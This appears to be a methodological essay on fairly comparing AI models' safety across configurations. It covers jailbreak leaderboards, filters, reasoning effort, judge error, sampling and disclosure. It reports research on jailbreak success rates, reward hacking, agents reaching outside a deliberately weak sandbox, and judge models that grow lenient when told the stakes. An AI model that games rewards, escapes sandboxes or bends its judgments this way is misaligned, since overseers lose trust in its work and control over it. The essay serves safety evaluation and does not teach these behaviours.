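| Reasoning effort | High for Gemini and Grok; medium, then high, for Claude and GPT | Not given | Maximum for GLM-5.2 |
| Blocked request | No separate rule; an answer with no harmful content is a failed attack | Not given | Same as a refusal, in a test of exploit writing |
| Headline result | Two of four current models had no universal jailbreak | The leader changes with the test | GLM-5.2 answers more sensitive biology questions than US models |

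### What "identical conditions" covers

FAR.AI wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it tested four leading models "under identical conditions". Each model faced the same 1,500 attacks. FAR.AI assembled 1,000 of them at random from a toolkit, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. The attacks were fixed in advance, so none adapted to a model's answers. FAR.AI sent them as ordinary chat through each developer's own API, with no agent software, and used the same automatic judges throughout.

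The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. To save money, FAR.AI tested each attack in stages, on eight requests per field, then 24, then all 72. It dropped any attack that worked on fewer than half the requests at either of the first two stages. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that field.

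| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The $14,000 figure is the least an attacker would probably have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. FAR.AI calculated this minimum rather than measuring an actual price because the random search found nothing. A longer search that also failed would have raised the figure without any change to the models. FAR.AI's claim of a spread of "over a hundredfold" compares this minimum with Grok's $58. Compared with Gemini's $278, the ratio is about 50. All the figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

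Several other conditions differed between the models. FAR.AI ran Gemini and Grok at high reasoning effort, the top setting for both, but started Claude and GPT at medium and planned to use high only for attacks that passed the first stage. It tested Gemini two weeks before the other three. It capped answers at 128,000 tokens for Claude and GPT, 30,000 for Grok and 8,192 for Gemini, though it found signs of a cut-off answer in fewer than 0.1% of cases under the lowest cap.

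Timm and colleagues argue that the difference in reasoning effort can't have made Claude and GPT look safer, because more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. The evidence on harmful requests is more mixed, as an earlier section showed. But in Ri and colleagues' tests, switching reasoning on or off usually didn't change a model's verdict on a request, so raising effort from medium to high seems unlikely to turn zero universal jailbreaks into dozens.

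The safeguards also differed, because FAR.AI set out to compare them. Its leaderboard ranks deployed systems as an attacker meets them through the API. FAR.AI had no runs with the filters off, so the leaderboard doesn't rank the underlying models' training. Timm and colleagues write that the strongest results "appear to be" the product of more than a year's work on layered defences. That is plausible, given how much Anthropic's classifiers reduced jailbreaks in the company's own tests, but the leaderboard can't confirm it.

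### A judge that misses successes

FAR.AI judges answers with three automatic graders, all running on GPT-5.4-mini. They check whether an answer complies, whether it is relevant, and whether it contains enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. An attack succeeds only if the answer passes all three checks. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand to test this method. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

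With a miss rate that high, the 75% threshold is much stricter than it looks. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76% on average and barely qualify. In biology, where the graders missed about a third of the real jailbreaks, the same attack would average about 67% and usually fail to qualify. The misses can't really be spread that evenly, because Grok 4.5 still had 385 universal jailbreaks. But the counts are probably too low, and a count of zero in biology is weaker evidence than a count of zero in hacking, where the graders missed 11% of the real jailbreaks.

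This affects how to read one of the paper's findings. Expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, and Timm and colleagues conclude that the new model eliminated them. The same graders scored both models, so there probably was some improvement, but it could be much smaller than a fall from ten to zero suggests. The count would also fall to zero if the attacks' scores dropped from just above the threshold to just below it. In random search, Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks overall than Grok 4.3.

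Timm and colleagues also say the graders' errors don't affect comparisons between models. They have good evidence for this with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, where the graders missed similar shares of the real jailbreaks (24.7% and 23.0%). The staff also checked 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but those models rarely gave harmful answers, so there were few successful jailbreaks for the graders to miss. Even so, the graders would have to be far worse on Claude and GPT than on the others to have missed dozens of universal jailbreaks.

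A request that a filter blocks produces nothing harmful, so it should count as a failed attack under these rules. *AIR-BENCH Live* also gave full marks for blocked requests, but it ranked the results as if they described the models themselves. FAR.AI's treatment makes more sense because FAR.AI claims only to measure safeguards, and an attacker doesn't care which layer stopped the request.

FAR.AI's two sets of requests are both harmful, so its test doesn't measure or penalize over-refusal, which is a real concern with Fable 5 in biology and chemistry. Scale Labs' FORTRESS leaderboard shows an over-refusal score in brackets beside each model's risk score. It ranks models by risk alone, so an overcautious model can come first, but readers can see when this happens.

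### Gray Swan's tracker has no single leader

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing the task. Another measures prompt injection. iAfrica reported the results for these two benchmarks, as did Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Reward hacking | Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks |
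|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | – | 94.3% |

OpenAI leads on one test and Google on the other, so a headline about the "safest developer" could name either company. Google ranks both best and worst, but with different models. Neither report gives a reward-hacking score for the Gemini 4 models, but OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places on that test, so the Gemini 4 models came eighth or lower if Gray Swan included them.

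The reward-hacking test has only 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, close to Anthropic's 4.1%. Astra's lead over the Claude models is smaller than the 4 points one scenario can add, so a slightly different set of tasks might reverse it. Replacing a few scenarios wouldn't be enough for Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash to catch up.

The prompt-injection scores have a different complication, because the attacker gets 15 attempts. If these were independent, each attempt would work about one time in six on Nemotron and one time in 650 on Gemini 4 Argon. The success rates per attempt would then differ by a factor of more than 100, while the reported scores differ by a factor of about 41. The scores also can't be compared with older Gray Swan results, such as Opus 5's 2.0%, because even two versions of the earlier benchmark gave different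 scores for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Neither report gives the reasoning effort, the system prompt or the state of the external safeguards. For reward hacking, the safeguards matter less, because filters seldom catch a model that cheats on a harmless task, but effort and the system prompt could change the result. For prompt injection, all three could matter. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8, probes and reasoning each more than halved the successful attacks. Without knowing these settings, readers can't tell how much of Google's lead over Nvidia, which makes Nemotron, comes from the models.

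According to iAfrica, Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. Gray Swan developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, so there is no obvious sign that the partnership helped Nvidia's score.

### Measuring the effect of an attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a family of safety benchmarks called AILuminate. Its newer Jailbreak Benchmark (version 0.5) centres on the Resilience Gap, the difference between how safely a model responds normally and how safely it responds to jailbreaks. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes the benchmark as a test of "AI systems" but the gap as a property of "a model". The distinction matters because a filter trained to catch jailbreaks would narrow the gap without changing the model.

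The gap between a product's normal score and its score under attack is also a poor basis for ranking. Suppose product A responds safely to 95% of hazardous prompts without an attack and 85% under attack, while product B scores 70% and 65%. B has the smaller gap (5 points against 10), but A is safer in both conditions. The gap is useful for showing how much of a product's ordinary safety an attacker can remove, as long as readers also get both scores.

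### DeepSeek's weights against American systems

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on frontier US models to follow malicious instructions that distracted them from the user's task.

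NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, didn't say in its announcement how CAISI ran the models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI used "locally run weights rather than vendor APIs". That can't be right for GPT-5 and Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release those weights. CAISI more likely ran DeepSeek's models itself and used APIs for the closed American ones, as it did in 2026.

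If so, the 94% describes a model alone, while the 8% may describe models with filters, and we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the filters. If the American models had also complied with 94% of requests, but filters had blocked eleven of every twelve harmful answers, the measured rate would still be about 8%.

Training probably still explains most of the gap. The requests TechRepublic describes were for phishing and malware, whereas the classifiers Anthropic had described in detail by then were for chemical weapons. A separate score for gpt-oss would help test this explanation because gpt-oss is an open-weight model like DeepSeek's, so CAISI could have run both on its own servers without filters. However, NIST's announcement gives only a combined figure for the American models.

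The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Its tone isn't neutral, which makes the settings behind its measurements more important but doesn't make the measurements wrong.

### CAISI's later tests

CAISI described its settings much more fully in July 2026, when it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For the safety tests, it used the American models through cloud APIs with the safeguards that the public gets. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, with the system prompt and other settings that Z.ai recommends. It warns that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. CAISI also ran DeepSeek V4 on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings.

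GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Its hacking results depended on the form of the test. It refused most of 30 chat requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of 10 agent tasks that involved writing exploits. A leaderboard that used only the chat requests would have made GLM-5.2's safeguards look quite strong.

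In the same assessment, CAISI used a different configuration to measure ability, with the American models' external safeguards turned off. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored 38.1 on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, against 21.4 for GLM-5.2. But the public can't get Opus 4.8 without those safeguards, while anyone can download GLM-5.2, so the weaker model might well be more useful to a criminal.

CAISI had access to versions of American models without their external safeguards, but used those versions only to measure ability. Running the malicious requests on them too would have shown how much of the safety gap came from training and how much from filters.

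### What counts as the shipped system when the weights are public

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines open-weight models as those whose weights are free to download, use and modify, which lets people run them outside the developer's app or API. Any filter on Z.ai's own servers doesn't apply to a copy running on someone else's computer. Each host decides which filters and system prompt to add, so deployments of the same open-weight model can differ in safety.

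CAISI's uneven comparison is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a criminal can get from each model. A criminal using Claude has to get past Anthropic's filters, while one running GLM-5.2 at home faces none. If anything, the test understates the difference, because people with the weights can also remove a model's trained refusals. CAISI left those refusals in place and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

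The same results don't show how safe Z.ai's API is for its customers, and they may exaggerate how much better the American companies are at training. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that a business that wants to host an open model itself wants to know that the model "has reasonable alignment built in". A test without filters is the relevant one for that business, at least until it adds its own filters.

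These differences may help explain why evaluators disagree about open models in general. Gray Swan found them generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed models, but *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports similar safety levels for the two groups, with open models notably worse only on biological risks. Developers of closed models have built some of their strongest filters for biology. If the monitoring project tested closed models with those filters on, the filters could account for much of the biology gap, though differences in training could produce the same gap.

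## Which configuration should a fair comparison test?

The right configuration depends on what the reader wants to know. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) argues that safety evaluations are experiments, and that readers should ask what the evaluators measured and which claims the result supports. People who compare AI models usually want to support one of four claims, and each needs a different test.

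| Question | Configuration to test |
|---|---|
| What does an ordinary user meet? | The product with its shipped defaults |
| What did the developer's training achieve? | The model with external safeguards off and other settings matched |
| What can a determined misuser get? | The weakest configuration on sale |
| What will happen in one company's product? | That company's own prompt, tools and filters |

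### The case for each target, and the case against

Someone who opens a chat app gets the developer's filters, prompt and reasoning setting along with the model. A test for that person should keep all of these unchanged, even where they differ between companies. The main objection is that if product A does better than product B, the tester can't tell whether A has a better-trained model or a stricter filter. Nobody can then predict what will happen when A's developer changes either one.

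A test for ordinary users also shouldn't treat every refusal as a success. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as measuring whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's example of a model that could score well on refusals by refusing every question about suicide, while failing to direct anyone to human help.

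To learn what training achieved, a tester has to turn the external safeguards off and give each model the same prompts, tools and effort. This is the only one of the four tests that reveals much about the weights, which matter to anyone who hosts an open model or worries about misconduct that filters don't catch. But identical settings can favour one model over another. In guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI says that building separate software for each system and task would be the ideal way to draw out a system's full ability, but calls this impractical. It suggests a fixed open-source tool for coding agents, such as its own Codex CLI. Rivals might reasonably object to being tested with OpenAI's tool. In 2025, OpenAI's models were similarly put at a disadvantage by a tool format that Anthropic had built for Claude.

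Testing without safeguards can also be dangerous. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic says its production safeguards would have added a missing layer of defence. When it replayed one scenario in a simulation, newer models took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. So a tester has to choose between a realistic environment, where a model can do real damage, and a safer one that the model may recognise as fake.

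A determined misuser will look for the configuration that is easiest to attack, so a comparison should use each company's weakest configuration rather than an average. Suppose attacks on company A's app work 1% of the time, attacks on its API 3%, and attacks on an older model it still sells 12%. Company B's rate is 5% everywhere. The two companies' averages are about equal, but a misuser who chooses A's older model will succeed more than twice as often as one who attacks B.

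One objection to testing the weakest configuration on sale is that nobody knows in advance which one that is. The configuration that complies most may not be the most dangerous, since an older model may agree to help with a weapon it knows little about. It is also unclear what counts as "on sale", because Anthropic sells Mythos, with its looser safeguards, only to vetted customers. A tester who treats Mythos as the weakest configuration assumes that the attacker can pass the vetting. It would be clearer to report one figure for what anyone can buy and another for what a vetted customer can.

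The test attacks also have to be as persistent as a real misuser would be. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models from five companies. Depending on the model, single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, and attacks over several messages succeeded 7.89% to 88.30% of the time. The models also ranked differently under the two kinds of attack. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* also reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests.

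Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index designed for this third target. To simulate "a motivated actor", the company tests closed models through their developers' own endpoints and runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers. The company also says the index should help people choose models for their own use cases, which is a different purpose. For a hospital that plans to put its own filter in front of an open model, this test would overstate the risk.

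An operator such as that hospital should test its own configuration, because the instructions it gives a model can greatly change the result. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes a test called Siren, in which agents do routine tasks in a deliberately weak sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) with something useful left outside it. Recent Claude models looked or reached outside the sandbox 21% to 32% of the time. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. A company that always states such rules would learn little from the higher figures.

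The result won't apply to other operators, though, and few of them can run enough tests to detect rare failures. Prompts that an operator has spent months adjusting to one model will also tend to work worse with a rival model. In a fairer trial, the operator would spend equal time adjusting the prompts for each model.

### When effort decides the winner

Suppose a tester gives models A and B 500 harmful prompts each, first at low reasoning effort and then at high. To judge a gap between two unsafe rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* prompts for each model, the tester needs its margin of error:

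95% margin = 1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

If the tester repeated the experiment many times with fresh prompts of the same kind, the measured gap would fall within this distance of the true gap about 95% of the time.

| Comparison | A unsafe | B unsafe | Gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at low effort | 10% | 6% | B ahead by 4 points | ±3.4 |
| Both at high effort | 4% | 8% | A ahead by 4 points | ±2.9 |
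| Average of the two levels | 7% | 7% | None | ±2.2 |
| A at high, B at low | 4% | 6% | A ahead by 2 points | ±2.7 |

B is safer at low effort and A is safer at high effort, and both gaps exceed their margins of error. This reversal is unlikely to be chance, because raising the effort lowered A's rate by 6 points and raised B's by 2, a difference of 8 points with a margin of about ±4.5. Giving both models the same setting therefore doesn't make the comparison neutral, since the choice of setting determines which model looks safer.

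The average of 7% for each model hides these differences. It also reflects real use only if half of all requests run at each effort level. If 80% run at low effort, A's overall rate is 8.8% and B's is 6.4%.

A's developer might run A at high effort and B at low effort, then announce a 2-point lead. That lead is within the margin of ±2.7 points, so it doesn't show that A did better even under these unequal settings. With about 900 prompts per model, the margin would shrink to 2 points, and with a few thousand, the lead would be clearly significant. The comparison would still be confounded, because adding prompts reduces random error but doesn't correct for mismatched settings.

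In its advice on statistics for evaluations, Anthropic encourages researchers to report a standard error with every score and to use it to quantify the difference between two models. Comparing the models' separate intervals by eye can be misleading. At high effort, A's interval runs from about 2.3% to 5.7% and B's from 5.6% to 10.4%. The slight overlap might suggest a tie, but the difference between the models' scores is well above its margin of error.

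### A grid small enough to run

Few testers can try every combination of settings, but four runs per model would cover most of what a reader needs.

| Run | Surface | External safeguards | System prompt | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consumer app | On | The product's own | Default |
| 2 | API | On | None | Default |
| 3 | API | Off | None | Default |
| 4 | API | Off | None | Highest |

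Run 1 tests the product that ordinary users get. Comparing runs 2 and 3 shows the effect of the external safeguards, and comparing runs 3 and 4 shows the effect of reasoning effort on the model alone. Runs 1 and 2 differ in several ways, so comparing them shows only the combined effect of what the app adds. A tester interested in misuse would repeat run 2 with stronger attacks, and an operator would add a run with its own prompt and tools. The choice of scaffold can also change how models rank, so any run with agents should use at least two scaffolds.

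Business Standard reports that Anthropic distinguishes observational tests of how a model behaves from causal tests of whether a particular change altered that behaviour. Run 1 by itself is observational. It can support the claim that "product A gave fewer harmful answers than product B", but the claim that "A's filters made it safer" requires runs 2 and 3.

This grid can miss interactions between settings. For example, effort might matter a lot when safeguards are on and very little when they are off, but none of the four runs combines high effort with safeguards on. Testing every combination of three settings with two options each would take eight runs.

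The tester should also name the main comparison before starting, in line with Anthropic's advice to define the measurement first. Six models form 15 pairs, so comparing every pair in each of four runs gives 60 comparisons. If all six models were equally safe, about three of the 60 would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a company could advertise whichever result favored its model.

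### How many prompts, and how many tries

Most sets of harmful prompts are too small to support the fine distinctions people draw from them. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, put the usual size at 100 to 500 prompts and cite studies that used as few as 40. If 75 attacks out of 150 succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 58%.

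A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts, varying the temperature (a setting for how random the model's word choices are) and the random seed. For 18% to 28% of prompts, the 20 answers did not all get the same label ("refuse", "partial" or "comply"). Some of this variation comes from the judge that labels the answers. For a Llama model, labels varied on 32% of prompts with one judge and 27.3% with another.

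These changes matter less for an overall score than they seem to, because many of them cancel out. How much repeated answers help depends on the model. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 10% of the time on a set of 500 prompts. If it always fails on the same 50 prompts, the margin of error is about ±2.6 points, even after asking every prompt ten times. If every prompt has a 10% chance of an unsafe answer, asking ten times cuts the margin to about ±0.8 points. Real models fall somewhere in between, so adding prompts is usually a better use of a fixed budget than adding repeats.

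Repeats are more valuable when the tester wants to know which prompts a model fails on. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, or ten when pooling several temperatures. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found a similar need for repeats in closed models. They ran 61 model configurations on jailbreak prompts in ten languages and looked for a single underlying factor that would explain most of the variation in whether answers were safe. The main factor explained 24% of the variation with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten. A test with one answer per prompt could therefore make a model's weaknesses look more scattered than they are.

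Zhang and colleagues found that models consistently gave more unsafe answers at higher temperatures, but in Larsen's study, small models complied least at the highest temperature, perhaps because their answers were less coherent. Testers can't correct for temperature afterwards, so they should hold it fixed where the service allows and report it.

A fair comparison also needs to give every model the same number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* re-examines a published claim that one jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The first method generated 392 answers to each prompt and counted as successful if the most promising one was harmful, while the second generated only one answer. The paper calls this a failure of conceptual coherence, meaning that the two numbers estimate different quantities and no sample size would make them comparable.

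In the paper's own experiment, researchers sent unmodified harmful prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a very high temperature. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the prompts. In another experiment, the success rate on a single try stayed near 20% at most temperatures, while the rate over 49 tries rose with temperature. A setting can therefore considerably change the results of a test that allows many tries, even if it barely affects a test that allows only one.

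Small technical choices can matter just as much. Beyer and colleagues attacked one Llama model with the same method under several set-ups that a careful researcher might use. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across the set-ups with a system message, and was 47% without one. If two teams each tested a different model with their own software, a 14-point gap between the models might come entirely from choices that neither team reported.

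### A judge that doesn't know the stakes

The same judge should score every model's answers, without knowing which model wrote them, under which configuration, or what depends on the result. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested the last of these in *Context Over Content*. They gave three judge models the same 1,520 responses, with and without a sentence about the consequences of the scores. One version of the sentence said low scores would lead to retraining, another said they would lead to permanent shutdown, and a third said high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

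The judges mostly became more lenient. A DeepSeek judge marked 33.1% of subtly harmful answers as unsafe, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. Its written reasoning never mentioned the consequences, so reading it wouldn't have exposed the bias. This 9.8-point drop was the largest shift among 72 results, but a developer that tells its judge "this evaluation decides whether we launch" could still inflate its model's safety score by a few points.

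According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that AI judges can favour models from their own developer, prefer longer responses, and rate a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning. Hiding the model's name only partly prevents favouritism, since a judge may recognise a familiar style. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) addresses favouritism by using judges from Anthropic and Alibaba to score models from other companies. This gets harder as a comparison includes more developers. If it includes every large company, none of their models would be a neutral judge, so checks by people matter more.

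Those checks have to cover each model separately. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which two systems both produce harmful answers to half of all attacks, and the judge is right about 80% of either system's answers. The measured attack success rate is still 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. A judge would produce those scores if it caught 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flagged 16% of its harmless ones, but caught 90% of the second system's harmful answers and wrongly flagged 30% of its harmless ones.

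If people have measured the judge's catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f* for a given model, the tester can correct the score:

estimated true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

This gives (46 − 16) / (76 − 16), or 50%, for the first system and (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), also 50%, for the second, so the 14-point gap disappears.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the human-labelled sample. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents under conversational attack, two people from outside the research team labelled 100 sampled cases for each of two judging tasks without seeing the AI judge's labels. That is good practice, but 100 random answers from a cautious model may contain only ten harmful ones. If the judge detected eight of those ten, its true detection rate could be from about 44% to 97%. Reviewers should therefore label extra answers of the kinds most likely to be harmful,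 and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

### Harmless prompts, blocks and missing answers

Every run needs harmless prompts on the same subjects as the harmful ones. Artificial Analysis uses both kinds and combines the results into one score that gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. A combined score can hide a large difference between models. With a hypothetical two-to-one weighting, a model that refuses every harmful request but answers only 70% of harmless ones scores 90, the same as a model that gets 90% of each right. The difference would matter to a chemistry teacher choosing between them, so the comparison should report both results.

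The prompts themselves need checking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* criticises a set of "harmful" prompts that includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The paper's researchers judged that, of the set's ten prompts on political activities, answering one would clearly breach OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed. A model that answers those two looks unsafe even though the policy allows it to answer.

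Sets of supposedly harmless prompts can include requests that a developer might reasonably want its model to refuse. Beyer and colleagues contrast a plainly harmless question about stabbing a balloon with a request for an email resembling a phishing attempt, which a model might justifiably refuse. They recommend testing only content that most or all developers consider harmful. Artificial Analysis limits its first index to harms that almost everyone condemns, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves out disputed subjects such as bias and manipulation.

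Testers should then separate at least five outcomes: a block by a filter, a refusal by the model, an answer from a fallback model, an answer from the tested model, and no usable result. If they can't tell a block from a refusal, they should record the case as unexplained. The judge can further sort the answers into safe and harmful. *TACT-Bench* separately records whether an agent explicitly refused during a failed attack, because an attack can also fail when the agent gets the task wrong.

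*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* leaves missing verdicts as missing instead of counting them as safe or unsafe. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful answers to 500 prompts, and 30 other answers are unreadable. Its unsafe rate is 4% if the unreadable answers count as safe, 4.3% if the tester leaves them out, and 10% if they count as unsafe. Publishing the number of missing verdicts lets readers check whether those verdicts could change the ranking.

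Scores from conversation tests are also comparable only if the models had the same number of turns. Anthropic fails a model if any of its replies in a simulated conversation is inappropriate, according to Business Standard. That is sensible for self-harm or fraud, where one bad reply can cause harm, but it makes failure rates rise with conversation length. A model with a 2% chance of a bad reply on each turn, independent of the other turns, would fail about 18% of ten-turn conversations.

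### Cost, access and terms of service

Testing six models in four runs, with 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts and five answers to each prompt, produces 120,000 answers for the judge to score. If people check 100 answers per model in each run, they have 2,400 answers to label, or twice the work if two people label each one. A full grid of 20 configurations would need 600,000 answers.

Testing the app is the slowest part. At the rate Wang and colleagues allowed themselves, collecting 5,000 answers from a single app would take 100 hours. Asking each prompt only once would cut that to 20 hours but widen the margin of error. If the company's terms forbid automated queries, testers need either permission or people to type the prompts. If they get permission, a developer that knows which accounts are theirs could treat those accounts differently, even unintentionally.

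The test can change the configuration. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more often for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and an account that sends hundreds of harmful prompts is likely to be flagged. If the tester sends all the harmful prompts first, the harmless ones may reach a stricter system than an ordinary customer would use. Spreading the prompts over several accounts wouldn't be realistic for every kind of user, but randomizing their order at least keeps the harmful and harmless sets comparable.

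Runs 3 and 4 depend on the developers' cooperation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes such arrangements but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions.

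Even with deep access to one company, a tester can't compare companies unless the others allow the same test. If one developer refuses to turn its filters off, the tester should leave that developer's cells blank for runs 3 and 4. Filling them with results from the filtered product would make the least cooperative developer look safest.

Testers with access to an unreleased model may also end up testing a different version from the one released. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that Anthropic described this version as stronger at AI research than the one it released. Testing the stronger version may be an advantage for a cautious risk assessment, but a buyer comparing products needs results from the released version, with a date. Testers can guard against unannounced updates by running all the models over the same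 days and repeating a small set of prompts at the end.

### What a comparison should disclose

Existing guidance covers most of this. OpenAI's guidance for third-party evaluators is the most useful for comparisons because it matches what evaluators should disclose to the type of claim they make. For a comparison of capabilities, OpenAI asks for the shared tasks, tools, scoring method, software, budget and known limitations. For a claim that safeguards are strong enough, it asks for the safeguard configuration, how evaluators tried to defeat the safeguards, and how much effort they spent. Ryan reports that, for safety tests in general, Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against experts, stating the statistical uncertainty, and documenting the configuration so that others can repeat the test.

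*Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, adds that small differences in prompts can affect results. It also asks evaluators to consider how much a model adds to what people can already find through a web search. That would help readers judge whether a gap between models matters, since a model that gives more "harmful" answers may add little danger.

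Government testers have shown that detailed disclosure is practical. In their joint report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), then the two governments' AI safety institutes, identified the model by its release date and printed the instructions for an automated grader in an appendix. Disclosure lets readers see whether two scores are comparable, even when outsiders can't repeat a test because it uses a private version of a model or secret questions.

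A comparison should disclose these settings for every model in it:

- **Version and dates:** the exact model name, and when the tests ran.
- **Surface:** app, API, coding tool or host, and the type of account.
- **External safeguards:** on, off or relaxed, and what happened to flagged requests.
- **System prompt:** the full text, or a statement that the tester couldn't see it.
- **Reasoning:** the effort level, any token limit, and the average number of tokens used.
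- **Scaffold and tools:** the software, who built it, and which model they built it for.
- **Sampling and attack:** temperature, answers per prompt, tries per attack, and turns per conversation.
- **Judge:** the model, its instructions, and its error rates on each tested model's answers.
- **Results:** separate counts of blocks, refusals, fallback answers, harmful answers and missing answers, for harmful and harmless prompts, with a margin of error on each gap.
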